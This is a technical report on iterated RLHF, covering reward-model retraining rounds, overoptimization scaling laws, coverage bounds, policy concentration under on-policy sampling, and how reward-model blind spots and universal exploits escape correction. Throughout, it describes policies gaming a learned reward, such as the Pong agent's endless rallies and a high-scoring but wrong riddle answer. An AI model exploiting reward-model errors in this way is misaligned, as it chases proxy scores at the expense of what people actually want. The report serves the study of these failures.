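# Narrowing reward-model coverage and compounding overoptimization across rounds of RLHF

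## How reward models are retrained in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF suits tasks where recognizing a good answer is easier than writing a rule for one. It also saves labor, because the reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has time to read.

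The reward model scores responses. The language model being trained is called the policy, which is formally a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the whole sequence several times. After each round, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize the policy again. Each new reward model therefore learns from responses that an earlier reward model helped to shape, and researchers have reached different conclusions about how this affects its errors.

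### One round of RLHF

The first round starts from the SFT policy, a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT on human rankings of model outputs, and people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training data for InstructGPT's reward model covered about 33,000 prompts, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

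The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Call its scores for the two responses r0 and r1. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons, turns them into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r1 − r0))

Suppose the scores are r0 = 1.5 and r1 = 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the person chose the first response, the training loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between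 two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73, so a comparison constrains only the gap between the two responses the person saw, and the reward model scores every other response by generalizing.

The last step optimizes the policy, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes many small updates. The quantity to maximize is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, here the SFT policy:

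r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty per nat. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.3 higher than another, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of about 20. If it scores 1.0 higher, the factor is about 22,000. Small errors in the score can therefore cause large shifts in what the policy produces.

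*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) gives several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps the policy within the range of responses where the reward model is valid. On the style tasks, where people were asked to judge only style, it also kept the text coherent.

### Overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score from the trained reward model. The gold reward is the score from whatever standard counts as true, which in practice means people's judgments. Optimizing the proxy usually raises both for a while. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has stalled or begun to fall. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse at the same task on new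 ones. An overoptimized policy gets higher proxy reward even on new prompts, but this improvement no longer raises the gold reward.

Collecting human labels throughout a training run is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold reward at any distance from the starting policy.

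The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado and its sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate (on this one the score had recovered to 0.55 at n = 30,000), but the average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly as n increases.

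Gao and colleagues fitted that shape with two curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and R is the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how steeply gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. Each method has its own values. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. Since best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, 4 nats corresponds to picking from about 150 responses. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, gold reward peaks at d ≈ 4.5 (20 nats) with a gain of about 1.8, and the gain is gone by d ≈ 12.2. The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen on data up to n = 1,000 and held when checked up to n =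 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

They interpret the coefficient a as reflecting ordinary noise in the reward model, which makes the proxy overestimate the gold reward. They attribute most of b to the policy leaving the distribution on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

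The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In these experiments it worked like early stopping, halting the policy sooner without changing the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The researchers warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They found that a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced final performance.

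Collecting more comparisons also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gain in gold reward grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as M increases 500-fold. Their theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any information about the rewards, and in their experiments every pair came from one fixed policy. Iterated RLHF violates this assumption because earlier labels shape the policy that generates later pairs. The paper leaves such adaptive collection to future work, so its result does not limit what retraining could achieve.

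### Why developers began to retrain

Researchers made the case for collecting feedback during training before they applied the method to language models. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The agent acted and learned from predicted reward while people compared clips of its recent behavior and the reward model trained on all comparisons so far.

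To find out what each part of the method contributed, the researchers removed the parts one at a time. In one variant, they gathered all comparisons at the start of training. These offline reward models performed poorly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers attributed this to changes in the situations an agent meets as it learns. A reward model trained on early behavior captures only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part can produce behavior that scores badly under the true reward. They concluded that human feedback has to be collected throughout reinforcement learning.

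The comparison is clean, with simulated labels and several runs per task, but it is an extreme case. The early clips came from an agent that had only begun to learn, starting from random behavior, whereas an SFT policy already writes passable answers. Ziegler and colleagues tested retraining on a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their online version retrained the reward model 19 more times after the initial training, restarting training each time on all the labels collected so far. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. On two style tasks with 5,000 comparisons each, the two versions did equally well. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the style tasks may need very little data.

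Their summarization result also shows a problem that retraining can't fix. The policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. That kind of error is in the labels, so a reward model that fits them perfectly will reproduce it.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes three steps "that can be repeated iteratively", although in practice the team kept adding labels while it revised its procedures and did not run cleanly separated rounds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons if they all come from the SFT policy, because they don't cover the outputs the policy produces after training.

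### The iterated loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, wrote the loop out as an algorithm before running it for four rounds, over which overoptimization tended to shrink. Call the SFT policy π0. Round k then goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, the latest policy, π(k−1), generates two responses.
2. People, or a gold model in simulations, mark the preferred response. The labeled pairs form the new dataset for round k.
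3. The developer assembles a training set from the datasets of rounds 1 to k. (Open choice: which data?)
4. A new reward model trains on that set, starting from the same initial checkpoint in every round.
5. The developer decides which reward the policy will optimize, given the k reward models trained so far. (Open choice: which reward model?)
6. The developer picks the policy from which optimization will start. (Open choice: which starting point?)
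7. Reinforcement learning optimizes the policy against the reward, with a KL penalty, and produces πk.

Each reward model can be trained on data from the latest round only (replacement) or from all rounds so far (accumulation). With 1,000 new comparisons per round, the fourth reward model trains on 1,000 comparisons under replacement and 4,000 under accumulation, which takes more compute with every round. A compromise is to draw a fixed-size sample from all the rounds. Replacement keeps the data close to what the policy currently produces, but it discards people's judgments of the policy's earlier outputs.

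The obvious choice of reward is the newest reward model's score. A developer can also average the scores of all the reward models so far, average their weights into a single model, or take the lowest score that any of them gives. With the lowest score, a response earns a high reward only if every reward model rates it highly. An exploit, meaning a response pattern that a reward model scores higher than the gold reward does, therefore has to work on all of them at once.

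Each round, the policy can restart from the SFT policy, continue from where the last round ended, or start from a point between the last round's starting and final weights. Continuing saves computation, but bad behaviors from earlier rounds stay in the weights, and Wolf and colleagues point out that later training may be unable to undo them. Restarting removes those behaviors from the weights, but the policy can learn them again if the new reward model still rewards them. The starting point can also change the reference policy for the KL penalty. When Wolf and colleagues used an in-between start, they measured the penalty from that start, so the reference policy shifted every round.

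What should the loop gain, if it works as intended? Gao and colleagues derived a prediction from their reinforcement learning curve. Let the policy cover a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, and assume that distances add up and that a and b stay the same throughout. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

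Using k rounds instead of one adds b·d·log k to the gain in gold reward. In the illustration above, with a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the gain from about 1.8 to about 4.3. Returns diminish, since going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Extra rounds do not change the losses in the a term, such as those from ordinary noise. The authors expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and left open how well its assumptions hold in practice.

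The prediction depends mostly on the assumption that b stays constant, meaning that each retrained reward model is as reliable around the new policy as the first one was around the SFT policy. If b falls from round to round, the loop will do better than predicted, but if b rises, its errors will compound.

Retraining could repair the reward model's errors or let them persist. When the policy finds an exploit, examples of it may appear in the next round's comparison pairs, where people mark them down and the next reward model learns to score the exploit lower. However, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes feedback between the two models, in which the policy generates the data that trains the reward model and the reward model supplies the scores that train the policy. If the policy settles on fewer kinds of response, it yields fewer kinds of comparison,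 so retraining may narrow the data and leave errors that no comparison exposes in place for the next round.

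## How training on the latest policy's outputs narrows the data

A reward model is most reliable on responses similar to those in its training comparisons. Coverage describes how well its training data represent the responses it must score, so the same dataset can cover one policy well and another badly. In iterated RLHF, the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the responses to be scored both change as the policy changes.

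### Defining coverage

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formal measure. Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and D_policy the distribution that the policy produces. The density ratio compares them for a prompt x and a response y:

w(x, y) = D_policy(x, y) / D_train(x, y)

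A ratio of 10 means that the policy produces this response ten times as often as the training data contain it. The chi-square divergence measures how far the ratios stray from 1, averaged over the training data:

χ² = E_train[(w − 1)²] = E_train[w²] − 1

Tang and colleagues use √(1 + χ²) as their coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the policy's distribution matches the data's and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are rare in the data, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. If the policy can produce a response that has zero probability in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

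The coefficient limits how wrong the reward model can be on average. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the error is the reward model's score minus the true reward. The average error over the policy's responses equals the average of w times the error over the training data. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

|average error on the policy's responses| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error on the training data)

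If the root-mean-square error on the training data is 0.05, a coefficient of 1.5 keeps the average error on the policy's responses below 0.075. With a coefficient of 7, the limit rises to 0.35, a third of the reward range.

This reward-shift term is one of three in the full bound, which limits the gap between the objective measured in training and the policy's true objective. Another term comes from capping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. The third is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer uses more prompts and responses. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, a penalty weight of 0.1 and log-probability ratios capped at 5, the sampling error term is about 0.04 at 95% confidence. More prompts and responses do not reduce the reward-shift term, which shrinks only if the reward model fits its training data better or if those data more closely resemble the policy's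 outputs.

The bound is often too loose to give a useful numerical limit on the error. The coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the policy's distribution from the training data's. Picking the best of 150 responses (about 4 nats) gives a coefficient of about 8.7. At 20 nats the coefficient is at least 22,000, and the bound allows errors far larger than the reward range. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't observe the training error in the formula, since comparisons record only which response people prefer, not its true reward. The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes errors grow. It describes a worst case in which the errors are largest where the policy has moved. RLHF makes that case more likely than usual because optimization moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

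Tang and colleagues split coverage into two parts because both the prompts and the responses can shift. The full coefficient is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a response coefficient. Suppose 90% of the labeled prompts were general chat and 10% were about code, but half of the prompts the policy now receives are about code. The prompt coefficient is √(0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1), about 1.67, even if the policy answers as before. The response coefficient compares the policy's responses with the labeled responses to the same prompt, and takes the value for the worst-covered prompt. A developer can keep the prompts the same in every round, but the responses change with the policy, so the feedback loop in iterated RLHF mainly affects response coverage.

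The paper's practical advice favors retraining because collecting comparisons closer to the policy's own outputs lowers the coefficient. However, the analysis covers one policy at one moment, not how the data change over several rounds. On-policy data that cover the current policy well may cover other policies badly.

### How the policy concentrates

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) works out what happens when a policy keeps learning from comparisons of its own responses. It analyzes direct preference optimization methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It focuses on Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), applied to a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses.

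IPO looks for the policy that is most likely to win a comparison against a response from the data, minus a KL penalty. Let P be the table of probabilities that people prefer one response to another, μ the distribution from which the compared responses come, and π_ref the reference policy. With unlimited comparisons, the solution is

π_new ∝ π_ref · softmax(β · P · μ)

The product P·μ lists each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. A higher β means a larger update. This β is the inverse of the penalty weight in the earlier RLHF formula, so β = 2 here corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.5. The solution has the same form as the exact RLHF solution, with the average win rate in place of the reward model's score.

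Two settings turn this formula into a loop:

- λ is the share of compared responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed distribution, such as an earlier model.
- α controls how closely the reference policy follows the current policy. With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 it becomes the current policy in every round.

The entropy-collapse theorem assumes that responses have a consistent ranking and that preferences get no weaker as the gap in rank grows. It also assumes that each response does strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. If α = 1, the policy ends up putting all its probability on the top-ranked response, and after some point its entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) falls every round. If α is below 1, the policy keeps some variety, but it gets arbitrarily close to putting all its probability on that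 response as βλ/(1 − α) grows.

In each round, the log odds between two responses keep a fraction α of their previous value and gain β times the difference in the responses' average win rates. With α = 1, the gains keep adding up. With α = 0.9, the log odds level off at ten times the gain from one round if the win rates stay the same and the original reference is uniform.

### An example with three responses

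The following example was calculated for this report using Chen and colleagues' formula. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7 and A to C with probability 0.8. The policy initially gives each response equal probability, β is 2, and the current policy is both sampler and reference (λ = α = 1). Each dataset below contains 1,000 pairs sampled from the policy at that point.

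| Updates | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Pairs containing C | χ² of the uniform policy from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 556 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.346 | 0.232 | 410 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 69 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 4 | 51 |

After ten updates, only about 4 pairs in 1,000 contain C, down from 556 at the start. These counts cover only the latest dataset, and a developer who accumulates data would still have the early pairs.

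The last column shows how badly the data cover a policy that still uses all three responses equally. Such a policy produces C about 153 times as often as it appears in the late data, which accounts for nearly all of the divergence of 51. Uniform data cover the narrow late policy much better. The chi-square divergence of the late policy from uniform data is only about 1.4, because A is well represented in those data and the late policy produces it just 2.6 times as often as they do. The coverage coefficient is about 7.2 for the uniform policy on late data and about 1.5 for the late policy on uniform data.

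Narrow data can still cover the next policy very well. An eleventh update changes the shares so little that the new policy's chi-square divergence from the latest data is about 0.004, which is almost perfect coverage by the standard of the reward-shift bound. The lost coverage matters only for a policy that produces C more often.

In this example, the refreshed reference causes all the concentration. A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's against every opponent, and B's is 0.2 higher than C's, so the mix of opponents in the data doesn't matter. With a fixed uniform reference, the shares would stay at the example's values after one update. With α = 0.9, they would eventually settle at the example's values after ten updates.

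The choice of sampler doesn't affect the policy in this example, so the policy can concentrate without its data narrowing to the same degree. Suppose half of the compared responses came from the original uniform policy (λ = 0.5). After ten updates, the policy would have the same shares as in the table, but 307 pairs in 1,000 would contain C, and the chi-square divergence of the uniform policy from the data would be about 0.34 instead of 51. Chen and colleagues argue that mixing in a diverse fixed source can't fundamentally prevent a policy from concentrating in the long run. But mixing can still preserve comparisons of responses that the policy now rarely produces.

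### How the choice of pairs changes the result

With other preferences, the sampler does affect the policy. Suppose that people prefer A to B 70% of the time, A to C 95% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Against C, the win rates of A and B differ by only 0.05, because both nearly always win. Against A or B, they differ by 0.2. Reducing C's share of the data from a third to 10% therefore raises the average difference from 0.15 to 0.185, so the next update separates A from B more strongly.

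Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this effect. When two responses differ mainly in how they compare with strong responses, sampling more of the highly ranked responses always widens the gap between the two. The researchers expect this pattern to be common because a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses but only a few serious candidates. A policy that samples mostly good responses therefore gets data that concentrate it further.

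Narrower data can also improve the ranking. If people prefer response X to Y and to Z with probability 0.55 each, and prefer Y to Z with probability 0.95, then a majority prefers X to either alternative, and X should rank first. Under uniform sampling, however, X has an average win rate of 0.53 and Y has 0.63, because Y beats Z so often. X has the higher average win rate once Z makes up less than a ninth of the data. Chen and colleagues showed that no fixed sampling distribution ranks such a majority winner first for every possible set of preferences, but that some distribution does for any given set. The distribution in their proof gives more weight to the preferred responses, and on-policy sampling tends to move the data in that direction.

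The paper's closest link to a loop with a reward model is its appendix on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method of the same family. DPO fits scores to comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss that trains a reward model. Chen and colleagues proved that the fitted scores do not depend on which pairs are in the data if and only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Otherwise, the scores depend on how the pairs were sampled, even with unlimited data.

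The probabilities for A, B and C in the table don't quite fit the formula. Scores that match 0.6 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C predict 0.78 for A over C, but the assumed value is 0.8. A reward model can't match all three probabilities, so the pairs that appear most often in its data have the most influence on its scores.

The appendix proves similar collapse and oscillation results for repeated DPO. Its equations also describe an idealized form of iterated RLHF, in which labels are unlimited, each response can be scored independently, each round's data replaces the old data, and the policy reaches the exact optimum. A real reward model learns from limited labels and uses the same parameters to score every response, so it makes errors that this theory leaves out. In the theory, the policy concentrates on the response that people actually prefer, which reduces variety but involves no exploit.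 Whether a real policy concentrates on a good response or on an exploit depends on the reward model's errors.

### Cycles and stability

The collapse theorem needs a consistent ranking, and combined preferences don't always provide one. If raters weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chen and colleagues analyzed the symmetric case, in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. The uniform policy is then a fixed point of the loop, but policies that start near it oscillate without settling if

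α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

When a = 0.2, each response wins 70% of its comparisons with the next. If all data are on-policy and the reference is fixed, oscillation starts when β exceeds about 8.7. With α = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 3.8. With α = 1, any update size causes oscillation as long as some of the data are on-policy.

When the policy oscillates, it returns to responses it had largely stopped producing. If the developer keeps only the latest round's comparisons, the reward model's training data has few examples of the responses that are about to become common again.

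Chen and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees the loop will settle, whatever the preferences:

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

The last factor is the spectral norm of the table P after subtracting 1/2 from every entry, which measures the overall strength of the preferences. It is about 0.37 for the three responses in the table, so with β = 2 and fully on-policy data, the loop is guaranteed to settle for any α below about 0.63. At α = 0.6, the shares settle at about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and 229 pairs in 1,000 still contain C. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example also settles at α = 0.9. There, C's share is only 0.002, so a loop that has stopped changing may still have very narrow data.

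To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They formed 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability, which gave them a table of preferences for each set. They kept the 4,924 tables with the kind of consistent ranking the theorem requires and the 118 with cycles, and ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on each. Raising either α or βλ pushed entropy towards zero on the ranked tables. On the cyclic tables it strengthened oscillation on average, but the effect varied widely between tables.

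These simulations support the claim that the collapse does not require unusual preferences. They are weaker evidence about real training, because nobody trained a language model or collected new labels between rounds. The 118 cyclic tables also don't show how often people's overall preferences form cycles, because the cycles come from how the researchers built the tables, which could compare A with B on correctness but B with C on verbosity.

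### Coverage collapse and reference resets

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use "coverage" for a property of the policy. Their response coverage is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the policy produces an optimal response. A value of 5 means that it takes about five samples to find an optimal response, so lower is better. Their analysis assumes that the reward function is correct and fixed.

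Training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method on which PPO builds, can provably make optimal responses exponentially rare while the expected reward keeps rising. The proof uses an example with one prompt and a starting policy whose response coverage is at most 6. The optimal response becomes so rare that REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to recover it, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best possible reward.

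The average reward can rise while coverage falls, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the policy gives the best response (reward 1) with probability 0.20, a nearly as good response (reward 0.95) with probability 0.70 and a bad one (reward 0) with probability 0.10. The average reward is 0.865. REINFORCE raises a response's logit, the number that determines its probability, in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average reward. The best response has the larger advantage, but the nearly as good one is much more common, so its logit rises by 0.060 while the best response's logit rises by only 0.027 (at a learning rate of 1). After this step, the average reward has risen to 0.876, but the probability of the best response has fallen from 0.200 to 0.198. The exact solution to the KL-penalized problem multiplies the probability of the best response by the largest factor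 and so can't lower it, which means the drop comes from the path that gradient training takes.

Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference policy to the latest policy at regular intervals and using a stronger KL penalty between resets. Each stage then makes a small improvement that is easier to compute accurately. If every stage is accurate enough, then for most prompts (at least 79% with 100 stages) the policy always stays at least half as likely as the starting policy to produce an optimal response. Their complete guarantees for specific algorithms mostly assume a simplified policy with adjustable weights on fixed features, and the analysis treats each response as a single unit instead of a sequence of words.

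This result need not conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that a fully refreshed reference causes collapse, because the two measure different things. Resets can preserve the policy's access to the best responses and still narrow the reward model's data. When each stage reaches its exact solution, the policy after t resets is proportional to the starting policy times exp(tηr), where r is the reward and η sets the size of each stage. The optimal responses become more common, and every other response eventually disappears. In the three-response example, A becomes so common over ten updates that Huang and colleagues' measure improves from 3 to about 1.14, while the number of pairs containing C falls from 556 to 4.

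Both outcomes affect what the next reward model can learn. If the optimal response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it has only about an 18% chance of appearing even once in 1,000 pairs, so labelers rarely get the chance to prefer it. If resets prevent this, the comparisons consist mostly of the favored responses. In practice these are the responses with the highest proxy reward, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they also have the highest gold reward. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the quality of the new comparisons when a developer combines resets with reward-model retraining, as Huang and colleagues report was done for DeepSeekMath.

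### When narrowing is harmless

Narrowing does no harm if the responses that drop out are bad and the policy never returns to them. The reward-shift bound depends only on errors on responses that the policy produces, so even large errors on a response that never appears again don't affect it. Dropping obviously poor responses also leaves more labels for close calls between good ones. In the three-response example, C loses to both alternatives. If those preferences are right, the developer loses little by no longer collecting comparisons that include C.

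The policy may return to earlier responses for several reasons. Cyclic preferences bring it back repeatedly, and restarting from the SFT policy restores the whole original range of responses at once. An error in the new reward model can also bring it back. After ten updates, C is about 400 times rarer than A. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a reward model that overrates C by 0.6 relative to A would multiply C's probability relative to A's by exp(6), about 400, making the two equally common.

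Reinforcement learning also samples far more responses than people can label. If C makes up 0.002 of responses, it appears in about 4 of 1,000 labeled pairs but roughly 200 times among 100,000 training samples. Four comparisons may be too few to correct C's score, while 200 samples give the optimizer plenty of chances to find a score that is too high.

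## Why some reward errors go untested and survive into later rounds

Retraining changes a reward model's scores only where they conflict with the new comparisons. A blind spot is a region of responses where the reward model's scores are wrong but don't conflict with its training data. The policy may never have produced such responses for people to compare, or it may have produced them in an earlier round whose data the developer has since dropped. The comparisons may also be in the data, but with the worse response marked as better because labelers made the same mistake as the reward model. Sampling more widely and keeping old data can supply missing comparisons, but they don't correct wrong labels.

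### Missing and discarded comparisons

Suppose the data for a prompt compare only responses A and B, and people prefer A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. A third response, C, does not appear in the loss, so scores of −5 and +5 for C fit the data equally well. If the data also compare B with C, and people prefer B 70% of the time, the two gaps add up to put A about 1.25 above C. If no chain of comparisons connects two responses, the data place no limit on the gap between them.

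A real reward model still scores C by generalizing, and that score may well be right. If it is wrong, nothing in the training data will show the error.

A handful of comparisons may not reveal a reward error either. In the three-response example from the previous section, only 4 of the latest 1,000 pairs contained C after ten updates. Suppose all four compare C with A, and people prefer A with probability 0.8. C still has an 18% chance of winning at least two of the four, which would place it level with or above A in those labels.

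Earlier rounds of that example contain far more evidence. About 1,700 of the 11,000 pairs in the eleven datasets (one from the starting policy and one after each update) include C. Accumulation keeps all 1,700, while replacement keeps 4. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from all eleven datasets would keep about 155 without requiring extra training compute.

When each round's comparisons replace the earlier ones, correcting an exploit can also remove examples of it from the reward model's training data. Suppose people mark down an exploit in round 2 and the new reward model penalizes it. The policy stops producing the exploit, so round 3's comparisons no longer contain it. A fresh reward model trained on round 3's data alone then has no examples of the exploit being marked down, and the policy may learn it again.

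### Why unlimited data can still give the wrong reward model

A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so an unlimited dataset from the SFT policy would eventually contain every comparison. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why this may not be enough:

1. People's true reward function usually lies outside the set of functions that the reward model can represent. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.
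2. With unlimited comparisons from the SFT policy, training finds the parameters θ° that have the lowest average loss on the SFT policy's responses.
3. After optimization, the policy produces different responses. The best parameters for those are θ*, which have the lowest average loss on the current policy's responses.
4. On the current policy's responses, θ° can do no better than θ* and will generally do worse. More data from the SFT policy bring the estimate closer to θ°, not to θ*.

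This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use. It does lasting harm here because a misspecified model will have errors somewhere, and they end up where training data are sparse.

Suppose answers come in three lengths, with true scores of 0 for short, 1 for medium and 0 for long, but the reward model can only add a fixed amount w for each step up in length. The SFT policy produces 49.5% short answers, 49.5% medium and 1% long. With unlimited comparisons from this policy, the best fit is w ≈ 0.885. The model then predicts that people prefer medium to short 71% of the time, close to the true 73%. It also predicts that they prefer long to medium 71% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. The data contain unlimited evidence of this error, but pairs of short and medium answers are about 50 times as common as pairs of medium and long ones, so they determine the fit.

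The paper illustrates the same effect with a policy that picks points on a plane where the true reward has many peaks. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was accurate near the initial policy but became less accurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. When the researchers reweighted the same comparisons towards the current policy and refitted the reward model, without collecting new labels, it became more accurate there. In this toy problem, the old data already held useful information about the new region that the unweighted fit had sacrificed.

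The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified. If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, unlimited data from the SFT policy would be enough. Small neural-network experiments in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* are consistent with this. The loop was particularly likely to fail when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could substantially improve the outcome. Modern reward models have billions of parameters, so lack of capacity is a less likely source of misspecification. But if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, no set of scores can match them all, whatever the model's capacity, so the fit still depends on which pairs are most common in the data.

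### How a universal exploit becomes invisible

A comparison can reveal an exploit only if the two responses differ in it. On-policy data should make such comparisons more common, because the policy now produces the exploit often. But when nearly every response contains the exploit, few pairs differ in it, so it can become almost as hard to detect as one that hardly ever appears.

To derive this, split the reward model's score into two parts:

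r(x, y) = s(x, y) + w · f(y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the response contains the exploit and 0 if it does not, w is the score that the exploit adds, and s covers everything else. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is the model's error on a pair times the gradient of the score difference. For the weight w, with y and y′ as the two responses, this gives

gradient on w = (predicted preference for y − people's preference for y) · (f(y) − f(y′))

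The last factor is 0 if both responses contain the exploit (1 − 1) or if neither does (0 − 0). Such a pair gives no gradient on w, no matter which response people prefer or how wrong w is.

If a share p of responses contains the exploit and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, exactly one of them contains it with probability 2p(1 − p). If the second response comes from an older policy whose share is q, the probability is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The table gives the expected number of these informative pairs in 1,000. The figures are derived from the loss, not measured in an experiment.

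| Share of current responses with the exploit | Both responses from the current policy | One response from an older policy with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 820 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 892 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 899 |

Suppose people prefer the response without the exploit 60% of the time, other things being equal. With 20 informative pairs, there is about a 13% chance that most labels favor the exploit. With 180 pairs, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

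The overall share of responses that use an exploit can make the data seem more informative than they are, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Suppose the policy always uses the exploit on 90% of prompts and never on the rest. Calculating from the overall share of 0.9 gives 180 informative pairs in 1,000, but there are actually none, because either both responses in a pair use the exploit or neither does.

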